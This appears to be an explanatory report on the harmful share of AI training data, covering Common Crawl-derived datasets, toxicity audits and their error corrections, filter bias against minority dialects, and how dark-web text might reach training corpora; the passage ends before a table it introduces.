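# Do AI systems that know more than people still carry harm from human training data?

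## What are AI systems trained on, and in what sense do they exceed human knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built around one. A model gets its knowledge and abilities from a learning procedure that developers run over an enormous body of text, most of which people wrote for other people to read. The text includes textbooks, research papers and patient explanations on hobby forums, but also racial abuse, scam emails, bad medical advice and plain mistakes. Image generators learn in a similar way from pictures and their captions. By late 2026 the strongest models score above specialists on some examinations and have contributed to new mathematical proofs, which raises the question of whether the worse part of their training text still matters.

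### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word. For example, if a page in the dataset contains the words "Your account has been suspended", the model receives "Your account has been" and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might follow. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "suspended". A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6, while a probability of 0.8 gives about 0.2. The procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. Over a vast number of these steps, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and some reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

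Banks and fraudsters both send messages saying that a customer's account has been suspended. Training penalizes a model's prediction errors on both messages in the same way, because the formula does not include truth or the writer's intentions. Baack (2024) explains in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* that the data are too large for anyone to create, label or review by hand. Training produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user types. It follows instructions unreliably and, Baack warns, is very likely to reproduce biased or otherwise problematic material from its data.

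Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. Baack, who calls this stage fine-tuning, describes how OpenAI made ChatGPT from GPT-3. Paid workers wrote ideal answers to sample questions. They also ranked several of the model's answers to the same question from best to worst, and OpenAI then adjusted the model towards the kind of answer they ranked highly. Post-training therefore adds human judgement and more human writing, though the writing is commissioned and there is far less of it than in pretraining. Developers also use rewards that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests, and in those cases people contribute mostly by choosing the task. But every version of post-training starts from the parameters that pretraining produced.

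### Common Crawl and the datasets made from it

Much of the text used for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit in California. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* puts its share of GPT-3's training tokens at more than 80%. Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after leaving Google, because he feared that Google's store of web data would give the company a monopoly on innovation. The organisation, which had three employees when Baack studied it, runs an automated program that saves web pages, and it gives the archive away. By 2024 the archive held more than 9.5 petabytes of data, dating back to 2008.

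Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that the archive is "very, very small" compared with the number of web addresses in existence, though journalists and consultants sometimes describe it as a copy of the internet. The crawler favours sites that many other sites link to, so communities with little presence online are less likely to appear. English is the most common language. Facebook and the *New York Times* block the crawler from most or all of their pages, and the archive's copies are incomplete even for sites that allow it in. Facebook's block keeps out a great deal of ordinary conversation and presumably a fair amount of abuse.

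Common Crawl deliberately does not clean the pages it collects, because it also wants to serve researchers who study hate speech. It leaves the cleaning to the people who build training datasets, and Baack lists the usual steps. Builders keep pages in the language they want, very often only English. They drop pages that contain certain keywords and apply rough rules, such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark. Some train a classifier, a small program that scores how closely a page resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia, and discard pages below a chosen score. Finally, they remove duplicates.

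Google's parent company Alphabet made the dataset C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) by filtering Common Crawl. Its builders removed every page containing a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. The list targets pornography, but it also removed harmless pages by and about gay and transgender people. It would probably miss a well-spelled phishing email, which is unlikely to contain a listed word. Classifiers have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the pages chosen as examples of quality. For its own filtered version, Pile-CC, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI used a classifier whose examples were pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. Baack points out that Reddit's users are a narrow group that includes some toxic communities. FineWeb is a newer filtered version of Common Crawl. In *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived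 from Common Crawl*, Hagar and Bandy (2025) published statistics on the sites in 96 snapshots of the archive, along with the web addresses in C4 and two similar datasets, so that others can see what such filters keep and discard.

Image datasets also come from Common Crawl. It stores almost nothing except text, but the text of a web page includes links to its images and often a short description of each, known as alt text. The nonprofit LAION extracted these pairs of images and descriptions to make LAION-400M, and later used Common Crawl to make a larger dataset, LAION-5B.

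This evidence doesn't show exactly what went into the latest commercial models. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and Baack found that OpenAI and Meta had already released GPT-4 and Llama 2 without any information about their training data. Outside researchers mostly study the open datasets as a stand-in for the closed ones. That seems reasonable for judging the general character of the material, but less reliable for estimating exact proportions.

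### Three senses of exceeding human knowledge

AI systems exceed individual human knowledge most clearly in breadth. Nobody reads billions of web pages, so a model trained on them can answer questions in more subjects than any one person can. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, lists the model's scores on tasks as different as transcribing printed string quartets, answering health professionals' questions and breaking into software. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions across dozens of academic fields, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

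Both models had tools, so those scores mix what a model has learned with what it can look up or compute. OpenAI gives no human score for comparison. A system that gets a third of the questions wrong also has wide knowledge with many gaps. For example, Astra scored only 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a biology benchmark.

A stronger claim is that models beat experts on set tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that specialists could answer and other people mostly could not, even with a search engine. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.0%, or about 190 correct answers. The figure in circulation for people with doctorates is 69.7%, or about 138 correct answers, but it deserves some caution because the source used here is an anonymous leaderboard, insidejob.pages.dev's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). The test has little room left to separate the best models, because Google's Gemini 3.8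 Flash scored 95.3%, one or two questions behind Astra.

The equivalent in mathematics is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. Astra scored 97.6% on the second version. According to a blog post by the software company Vellum, Epoch notes that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which is awkward for a company reporting its own score. This arrangement probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Claude Fable 5.1 reached 87.8%. A more basic limit of any such test is that people had to write the answer key, so a model with a perfect score has outdone the individual experts who took the test but only matched the people who set it.

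Exceeding human knowledge can also mean producing a result that no person had, and the evidence on this has changed within months. In the most striking case, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the volunteers and organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

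The theorem therefore looks about as secure as a day-old theorem can be, but it is less clear how much Claude contributed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports Alpöge's account that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, he said, adding that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense". Lean can verify the proof but not who came up with each idea, and Alpöge, the only witness, works for the company that makes Claude. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the argument also still has no readable explanation. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance before it awards its $1 million prize for a solution. In December, International Business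 Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a larger and rougher set of results, 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, or about one family for every eleven problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked OpenAI to publish the failures as well. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, and some did. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about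 OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after the release and revised 14 more.

Even a Lean proof may not match the accompanying paper or show where its ideas came from. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper's argument, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. The dispute matters for the phrase "a result no person had"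 because the central idea of a correct proof could still have come from a person.

Novelty comes in degrees. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents ten results from an internal version of Astra, each with a Lean certificate. OpenAI said that the model produced the mathematical arguments and people helped prepare the manuscripts. Scientific American examined an Astra result and traced the key step to ideas from two human papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Plenty of good human mathematics also joins two existing ideas, so this is a weak reason to deny that the theorem is new, but it is a decent reason to doubt that a model that proves new theorems no longer relies on human text.

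### Net harm compared with what?

Whether a model does more harm than good depends on what it is compared with, and arguments about training data regularly switch between three alternatives. Net harm here means the extra harm a model causes relative to a stated alternative, minus the extra benefit. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how much the choice of alternative matters.

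| | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No model at all | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker model, trained on everything | 4 | 40 |
| Stronger model, trained on filtered data | 6 | 98 |
| Stronger model, trained on everything | 10 | 100 |

Compared with having no model at all, the stronger model trained on everything has a net harm of 10 minus 100, or −90, which is a large net benefit. A company that says its product does far more good than harm is making this comparison, and it may well be right. But the figure doesn't show whether the abuse and fraud in the training data benefited anyone.

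To measure the net harm of training on everything, we have to compare the model with the same model trained on filtered data. Filtering would have avoided 4 units of harm but lost 2 units of benefit, so training on everything has a net harm of +2. The model is a great benefit to the world but still worse than it needed to be. This result depends on how much benefit the filter removes. If it had removed 10 units, for example by excluding medical pages along with pornography, the net harm of training on everything would be −6, and filtering would have been a mistake.

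Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one trained on the same data shows the effect of capability. In the table, harm more than doubles, from 4 to 10, but benefit rises by the same factor, from 40 to 100, and net harm falls by 54. Since the data are identical, the extra harm comes from what the stronger model can do with them, and the increase doesn't measure how bad the data are. This comparison is hard to make with commercial models, because developers usually change the data and the post-training along with the size. The clean cases come mostly from research families of models that differ in size and share one dataset.

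Real harms and benefits have no common unit, and there is no agreed way to weigh a correct diagnosis against a successful fraud. Researchers can still measure many of the relevant factors separately, starting with how much harmful text the datasets contain.

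## How much harmful text do web-scale datasets contain?

The best available estimate is that 2% to 5% of the English pages in the main open datasets are toxic, meaning they promote or carry out a harm. In the filtered datasets, toxic pages are outnumbered by topical ones, which discuss a harm without promoting it. The estimate comes from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, an audit by Microsoft researchers (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025). They used a detailed prompt to have OpenAI's GPT-4o label one million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb as safe, topical or toxic under five kinds of harm.

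The labels depend on what a page is for. A list of references for World Suicide Prevention Day is topical, while a page of advice on vomiting quickly and quietly is toxic. An IBM explainer on ethical hacking is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. Older tools mostly have two labels, safe and toxic, so they can easily give the suicide-prevention page and the vomiting page the same label.

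| Share of pages | Toxic: Common Crawl | Toxic: C4 | Toxic: FineWeb | Topical: Common Crawl | Topical: C4 | Topical: FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
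| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Total | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

"Ideological harm" covers misinformation, conspiracy theories and political radicalization. The toxic rows add up to slightly more than the totals because one page can fall under several harms. Even these small percentages amount to many pages. C4 has about 365 million pages, so 2.1% is nearly 8 million.

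FineWeb has less than half Common Crawl's share of toxic sexual pages (0.9% against 2.2%) but almost twice its share of toxic self-harm pages (1.6% against 0.9%), so it is almost as toxic overall as the raw archive. Filtering can't have added self-harm pages, so it probably raised their share by removing many other pages. Mendu and colleagues found that Common Crawl has more shopping pages, which quality filters tend to discard, while C4 and FineWeb have larger shares of news, health and law. If 9 pages in 1,000 promote self-harm and a filter removes 440 of the others, those 9 become 1.6% of what is left. Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts make up 91% of the toxic self-harm pages, and a quality filter may keep an article recommending a starvation diet because it looks much like any other health article.

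The same thing probably happened to topical pages, whose share rose from 3.4% to 10.6%. FineWeb has nearly three topical pages for every toxic one, so a filter that removed both would discard far more useful text than harmful text.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

With a million pages sampled per dataset, sampling error changes these totals by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Labelling errors matter much more. To measure them, Mendu and colleagues assembled a test set of 491 pages, each labelled by hand by two specialists. GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages (its recall), and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic (its precision).

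The researchers deliberately filled the test set with difficult pages. They started from a million random pages, used a broad prompt to pick out about 50,000 related to any of the five harms, drew a balanced selection from those, and added some unrelated pages. About a third of the test pages were toxic, but only 12 were toxic self-harm pages. GPT-4o caught 10 of those, but its reported precision of 59% means that it also wrongly flagged about 7 other pages. FineWeb's 1.6% for self-harm is therefore the least reliable figure in the table.

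It's tempting to correct the 3.9% for FineWeb by multiplying by the precision and dividing by the recall, but precision depends on how common toxic pages are. When a third of the pages are toxic, a few false alarms hardly matter. When about 4% are, the same rate of false alarms can swamp the real cases. The correction needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-toxic pages that the classifier wrongly flags:

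true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For FineWeb with a false-alarm rate of 1%, this is (3.9 − 1) ÷ (79 − 1), or about 3.7%. As a check, if 372 of 10,000 pages are toxic, the classifier flags 294 of them and 96 of the other 9,628, for a total of 390 pages, or 3.9%. The table below repeats the calculation for all three datasets, assuming the same recall in each.

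| False-alarm rate | Common Crawl (4.1% flagged) | C4 (2.1% flagged) | FineWeb (3.9% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate on ordinary web pages. It was around 6% in the test set, but most of those pages touched on a harm, so the rate on pages such as recipes and shoe shops must be far lower. Mendu and colleagues say that the typical false alarm was a page reporting someone else's hateful statement or violent act, which is topical text. If GPT-4o wrongly flags one topical page in ten and almost nothing else, the true shares of harmful pages would be roughly 4.8% for Common Crawl, 1.8% for C4 and 3.6% for FineWeb. This error rate is only a guess, but it suggests that FineWeb is somewhat cleaner relative to Common Crawl than the published totals imply, because FineWeb has more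 of the topical pages that cause false alarms.

The choice of model also affects the estimate. When Mendu and colleagues gave the same prompt to Google's Gemma 2, it found 23% of the toxic test pages, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. They had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, so these results are weak evidence about which model is better. But an auditor who had used R1 with the same definitions would have reported almost no toxic text on the web.

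### Other counts of the same kind of text

False alarms were a serious problem in a more recent count. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, scored documents from Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). Their classifier put 4.7% of documents at 3 or above, which they counted as harmful. They then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, Claude rated about 2.7% severe and 61% benign. The false alarms included source code, safety data sheets and records of who owns a web address.

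Claude also lowered the score of 85% of the level-3 documents. Even if every level-4 document and every level-5 document not found benign is harmful, the 4.7% falls to about 1.8%. The check covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed. Minder and colleagues deliberately accepted the false alarms because they were adding moral commentary to the flagged pages, and a needless comment does little damage. But without the second check, the 4.7% is nearly useless as an estimate of how much harmful text there is.

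In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched an earlier version of Dolma for a narrower category, extremist and hate speech. They used several models to check 200,000 random documents against three definitions of extremism. The number flagged ranged from 195 to 1,356, depending on the model and definition. GPT-4o mini then reviewed the flagged texts, and Mattheis, who studies extremism, closely read 30 of those it kept. She judged 10 to be extremist and 6 to be hate speech without an extremist narrative. The rest included news reports and heated political arguments from places whose politics she couldn't judge without more context.

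Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate from this that the sample contains about 100 such documents, or 1 in 2,000. They call this a lower bound because they had no good way to look for cases the models missed. At that rate, Dolma's roughly 5 billion documents would include 2.5 million. Even if they overcounted tenfold, they would still expect hundreds of thousands. Mendu and colleagues' figure for toxic hate and violence is four to six times higher, at 0.2% to 0.3%, but their category is wider, so the two results are compatible.

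Both figures are far from the first well-known estimate. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) examined 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl's crawl of late 2020 and reported hate speech on 4.0% to 6.4% of them. Two of its three methods were classifiers trained largely on social media posts, and the third counted words and phrases from a list. Mendu and colleagues put toxic hate and violence in Common Crawl at 0.2%, or 1.4% with topical pages included. Hate speech is unlikely to have become 20 times rarer on the web between the two studies. Luccioni and Viviano noticed that one classifier also flagged debates about racial supremacy, and that many of the pages flagged by the other were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. The result of their word count depended heavily on the threshold. 17.8% of pages had at least one term from the hate list, 6.4% had three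 or more, and 1.2% had ten or more.

The 2021 figure for sexual content, 2.4%, looks much closer to Mendu and colleagues' 2.2%. But it counts pages with at least one sexual term, and requiring ten terms would have lowered it to 0.7%. The 2021 results are useful as early proof that the material was there and survived some filtering, but newer figures have replaced them as measurements of how much there was.

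### Pages, words and languages

These percentages all count pages or documents, but models train on tokens, so a long page has more influence than a short one. Suppose 4 of 100 pages are toxic and the other 96 have 500 words each. The toxic pages make up 14% of the words if they have 2,000 words each, but less than 1% if they have 100 words each. The toxic share of what a model learns from could therefore be noticeably larger or smaller than Mendu and colleagues' 3.9% for FineWeb.

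Minder and colleagues are unusual in reporting both measures. The documents they flagged made up 4.7% of distinct documents and 5.5% of the tokens in their training data. The difference reflects repetition as well as length, because Dolma 3 repeats some documents two to seven times and the lower figure counts each only once. Accidental repetition is also common. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that over half the documents in mixtures such as the Pile and RedPajama have at least one duplicate. If the same scam letter appears 50 times in the training data, a count of distinct documents includes it only once and understates how much fraud the model was trained on.

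The percentages also describe English almost exclusively. Mendu and colleagues left other languages for later work, and their categories ignore local sensitivities. For example, a page recommending head massages could offend readers in a culture that considers the head sacred. Web text in some other languages also contains a lot of pornography. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) describes an earlier audit of CCAligned, a collection of matching texts in 119 languages built from Common Crawl. In 11 of the languages, more than 10% of the content was pornographic, and the share reached 24% for the pairing of English with Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. When a language has few web pages, a modest amount of machine-translated spam can make up a large share of its text. More recent filtering hasn't removed all such material. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports clusters of adult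 spam in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb.

### Searching a whole dataset

A sample of a million pages gives a good estimate of a common problem but may miss a rare one. A forum with 200 pages in a dataset of several billion would probably not appear in the sample. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, dealt with this by building a searchable index of the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2, about 1.5 terabytes of text. Like the index of a book, it lists the documents and positions where each word occurs. Most kinds of search took a fraction of a second, but searches that allowed for misspellings averaged about three and a half seconds in German.

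The team searched the index for slurs and insults from a published dictionary, and ran similar searches on parts of an English dataset, FineWeb-edu-score-2. A matching word was weak evidence that a page was harmful. The top matches for "vaccines cause autism" included pages making that claim, but also a parenting site explaining that the measles vaccine does not cause autism and a report of a court rejecting the idea. A search for "transtrenders", a derogatory term for some transgender people, returned the website of Transtrend, an investment firm, and essays criticizing the word. The German for "shut your face" matched a band's online shop that sells a mug printed with the phrase.

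So an index can't improve on Mendu and colleagues' percentages, even though it covers every page. It is good for finding specific text, such as a known extremist pamphlet or a passage that a model has just repeated word for word. A sensible audit would use a classifier to estimate proportions and an index to look for specific rare material.

### What filters catch and what they miss

Dataset builders can't afford to have a leading model read every page, so they rely on cheaper methods. The crudest is to discard pages that contain a word on a blocklist. C4's builders used a list of obscenities originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it cut the dataset from about 395 million pages to 365 million. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages by topic and found only 31% in groups that were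 largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics, though some of those pages may have been hateful and so rightly removed. Mendu and colleagues still counted nearly 8 million toxic pages among those that C4 kept. A blocklist can miss hateful innuendo and racy descriptions of people because they don't need obscene words.

Site blocklists filter by web address instead. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes using a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses, originally meant for controlling internet access in schools. Such a list is effective against pornography because whole sites specialize in it, but extremist writing is more scattered. The extremist and hateful texts that Mattheis confirmed all came from different sites, and most of the openly extremist sites contributed just one page to the sample of 200,000. The sample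 also held five pages from Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment that Dolma's builders could easily have blocked.

Quality filters mostly test a page's form. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) lists a widely used set of rules, which reject pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, pages whose average word length is under 3 or over 10 letters, and pages where more than 30% of lines end in an ellipsis. The rules also require at least two very common words, such as "the" and "of". They remove menus and gibberish, but a well-written scam letter can pass all of them.

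A more elaborate method scores each page by its perplexity, which measures how badly a small model trained on good text, often Wikipedia, predicts the page. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so a model that gives every token a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5. A low score means the page resembles the text the model was trained on. Luccioni and Viviano divided their pages into three equal groups by this score. Three or more sexual terms appeared on 3.1% of pages in the worst group and 0.4% in the best. For hate speech, one of their classifiers flagged 5.7% of the worst group and 5.8% of the best. The other flagged 5.1% of the worst group and 3.5% of the best, which is still a weak effect. People can write hate speech in complete, well-punctuated sentences, so a low perplexity doesn't rule it out.

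Classifiers trained specifically on harm should do better. Mendu and colleagues built one, HarmFormer, that is small enough to run on a large dataset. It found 81% of toxic pages overall but only 44% of those in the hate and violence category. These scores measure its agreement with GPT-4o's labels, and it also learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

### Whose text the filters remove

Word blocklists do the most damage to writing by and about minorities. Dodge and colleagues found that pages mentioning sexual orientation were more likely to trigger C4's list than pages mentioning race or ethnicity. They read 50 discarded pages containing the words "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. They also used a program that guesses a text's dialect. The list removed 42% of the pages classed as African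 American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. Part of the reason is that a word can be a slur from one speaker and friendly from another, and a list matches words regardless of who is writing.

Later work casts doubt on the exact rates. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American Language to check 1,054 texts that the same dialect program had picked out. The speakers found recognizable features of the dialect in only 23% of texts, even where the program was at least 90% confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% removal rate therefore covers both real dialect and mislabeled text, and the rate for genuine writing could be higher or lower.

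The bias itself looks real. Deas and colleagues used a separate tool to track 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and all 17 were rarer after blocklist filtering. They also tested 16 filters for language, quality and toxicity, and most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. The dialect is already scarce, appearing in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in the general datasets they studied and in 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that keeps only educational pages.

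The African American Language texts that remain after filtering also don't always represent how people talk. They include hip hop lyrics and social media marketing by companies imitating the dialect. Deas and colleagues report that over a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to generate, but this estimate is uncertain because the three speakers agreed very little on which texts those were.

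## Does material from the dark web reach training data?

Some text from the dark web has very probably reached training data, but apparently no one has published a count of it in Common Crawl, C4 or FineWeb. Ordinary web crawlers can't open dark-web sites, so the text would have to come from copies on the open web. The amount is probably small compared with the extremist writing, personal records and passwords that the open web supplies by itself.

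### Why ordinary crawlers can't open Tor sites

The dark web consists of sites that people can reach only through anonymity software, usually a free program called Tor. Tor sends traffic through a chain of relays to hide the network addresses of visitors and sites from each other. Sites on Tor are called onion services, and their names end in .onion.

When an ordinary crawler finds a link to wikipedia.org, it looks the name up in the domain name system, a public directory that returns the server's numerical address. The directory has no entries for .onion names, so the lookup fails and the crawler moves on without the page.

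A crawler running Tor would still need to know which addresses to visit. An onion address in the current format is 56 characters long, and Höller and Mayrhofer explain in *Evaluating Onion Address Collection Methods* that there is no way to list every address in use. Outsiders learn an address only if somebody shares it. In 2025 the two researchers collected addresses from public code on GitHub, the Russian search engine Yandex, records of computers on the Bitcoin network and a service that checks whether onion sites are working. Their collection of 482,614 addresses was the largest so far, but a third of the successful lookups they recorded on the Tor network were for addresses they didn't have.

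### How large and how illicit the dark web is

The Tor Project estimates that there are about 800,000 onion services. Many aren't websites. More than 14,000 are computers in the Bitcoin network, and some private messaging apps also run as onion services. Höller and Mayrhofer's crawler visited 2.9 million pages on Tor in 20 days. A longer project, *Dizzy* (2022), analysed about 63 million, probably including repeat visits to the same pages. ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found* puts Common Crawl's archive for December 2024 alone at 2.67 billion pages. Adding everything Dizzy saved would have made that archive about 2.4% larger.

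Estimates of how much of the dark web is criminal depend heavily on whether copies are counted. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela, Pastrana Portillo and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Snorkeling in dark waters*, reached 24,911 sites in a crawl that ended in April 2022, and 83% of them were exact or near copies of another site. Four categories that the researchers linked to cybercrime made up 74.4% of sites with copies included, but 38.1% when each site was counted once. Much of the difference comes from sites that mostly sell stolen card details, which had 866 distinct examples and nearly 14,000 copies. The lower figure is more relevant to training data because dataset builders usually remove duplicates.

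Even 38.1% is a rough figure. One of the four categories, "Locked", includes login pages and sites that the authorities had closed. Without it, the share falls to about 33%. The researchers also chose their starting points by searching for words common on underground forums, such as "drugs" and "carding" (trading in stolen card details), so they were more likely to find criminal sites. But they left general markets and pornography out of the total, although some of those sites are illegal too.

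Höller and Mayrhofer suggest that almost a quarter of Tor onion service use is not illegal, based on lookups of Bitcoin computers and of sites with public security certificates. This figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because they didn't examine what the other services were for.

### Public gateways to Tor

A Tor page can enter a training dataset most directly through a gateway, an ordinary website that fetches Tor pages for people who don't have Tor. A user adds an ending such as ".ly" to an onion address, which turns it into a normal web address. The gateway then requests the page through Tor and passes it to the user's browser (Zabihimayvan and Doran, 2019). An ordinary crawler can follow the same link and save the page.

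Crawling the dark web through gateways has worked in practice, at least for researchers and search engines. *Graph Theoretic Properties of the Darkweb* (2017) describes a crawl through a gateway called onion.link, which could reach every dark-web page that didn't require a login. Höller and Mayrhofer report that another team found more than 173,000 onion addresses in 2016 by searching for gateway pages in ordinary search engines. If C4 contained one page from each of those addresses, they would make up about 1 in 2,100 of its pages. By comparison, the audit by Mendu and colleagues found that roughly 1 in 48 of its pages is toxic. The first figure is only a guide to the scale, because some sites would have supplied many pages and others none.

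The route has since narrowed. By 2025, Höller and Mayrhofer could find only one gateway still running, onion.ly, which had about 2,300 results in Google. Some of those results were for addresses in an older format that had stopped working years earlier.

So training datasets plausibly include gateway pages, particularly datasets that draw on older crawls, but nobody seems to have shown this. It would be fairly easy to check for C4, because Hagar and Bandy have published the web addresses of its pages. Someone could search those addresses for the names of known gateways and count the matches.

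### Stolen data and copied posts

People also copy text from Tor to ordinary sites by hand. Ransomware groups, which break into an organisation's computers and demand payment, often run Tor sites where they publish files stolen from victims who refuse to pay. Anyone who downloads those files or copies messages from a criminal forum can post them on ordinary sites.

Links to dark web sites are easy to find on the ordinary web. Höller and Mayrhofer found 63,353 onion addresses by searching GitHub, and came across one file there with more than 12,000. An address contains none of the site's text, but small amounts of text also reach the ordinary web. *The Dark Side of the Language* (Ranaldi, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2022) reprints some short passages from Tor drug sites, including prices and doses, and the paper is on the ordinary web, where any crawler could collect it.

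None of this evidence traces a stolen record or a forum post from Tor into a training dataset, so this route also remains plausible but unproven. It would be much harder to check than the gateways, because a copied post has the web address of the site where someone pasted it, and usually nothing in the text identifies its original source. An auditor would have to search a training dataset for passages that match a large collection of Tor text.

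Legitimate publishers also copy text to the dark web. Höller and Mayrhofer found 4,044 ordinary websites that direct visitors to an onion version, probably for readers who want more privacy or live under censorship. These sites are very likely legal. Text from some of them is almost certainly in training data, but a crawler can collect it from the ordinary version.

### Ordinary pages that promote dark-web markets

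An ordinary website can advertise a dark-web market or explain how to use one, and a crawler can save those pages. Mendu and colleagues give such a page, the drug-buying guide, as an example of toxic text in their category of illegal activities. They don't say that they found it in one of the datasets.

They did find many toxic pages in the same category, which they define to include the promotion of dark-web markets. Smuggling accounted for 47% of the topic labels and hacking for 33%, but there is no separate figure for dark-web markets. C4 alone has hundreds of millions of pages, so it very likely includes some that promote such markets, although these have not been counted directly.

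A model may also learn more from these pages than from the markets themselves. A market listing can be as short as a weight and a price, while a guide explains the process in full sentences, which also makes quality filters more likely to keep it.

OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it does not "intentionally gather data" from the dark web. This is probably true, since deliberately crawling Tor would take a lot of work for a modest amount of text and, if the crawl included pictures, would risk downloading illegal images of child abuse. But the statement would still be accurate if dark-web text had arrived indirectly, through a gateway or a copied post. OpenAI also says that it filters out some unwanted material, but outsiders can't check how much dark-web material the filters catch.

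### Evidence from older language models

Another approach is to test whether language models handle dark-web text as though it had been in their training data. Ranaldi and colleagues used short texts from Tor drug sites and forums that other researchers had labelled legal or illegal. They used four early language models (BERT, ELECTRA, ERNIE and XLNet) to predict the labels. For comparison, they also used simpler methods, one based on the words in a text and another, called KERMIT, based on its grammar.

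The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the methods. There were equal numbers of legal and illegal texts, so guessing would score about 50%. The last column is for methods trained on drug texts and tested on forum texts.

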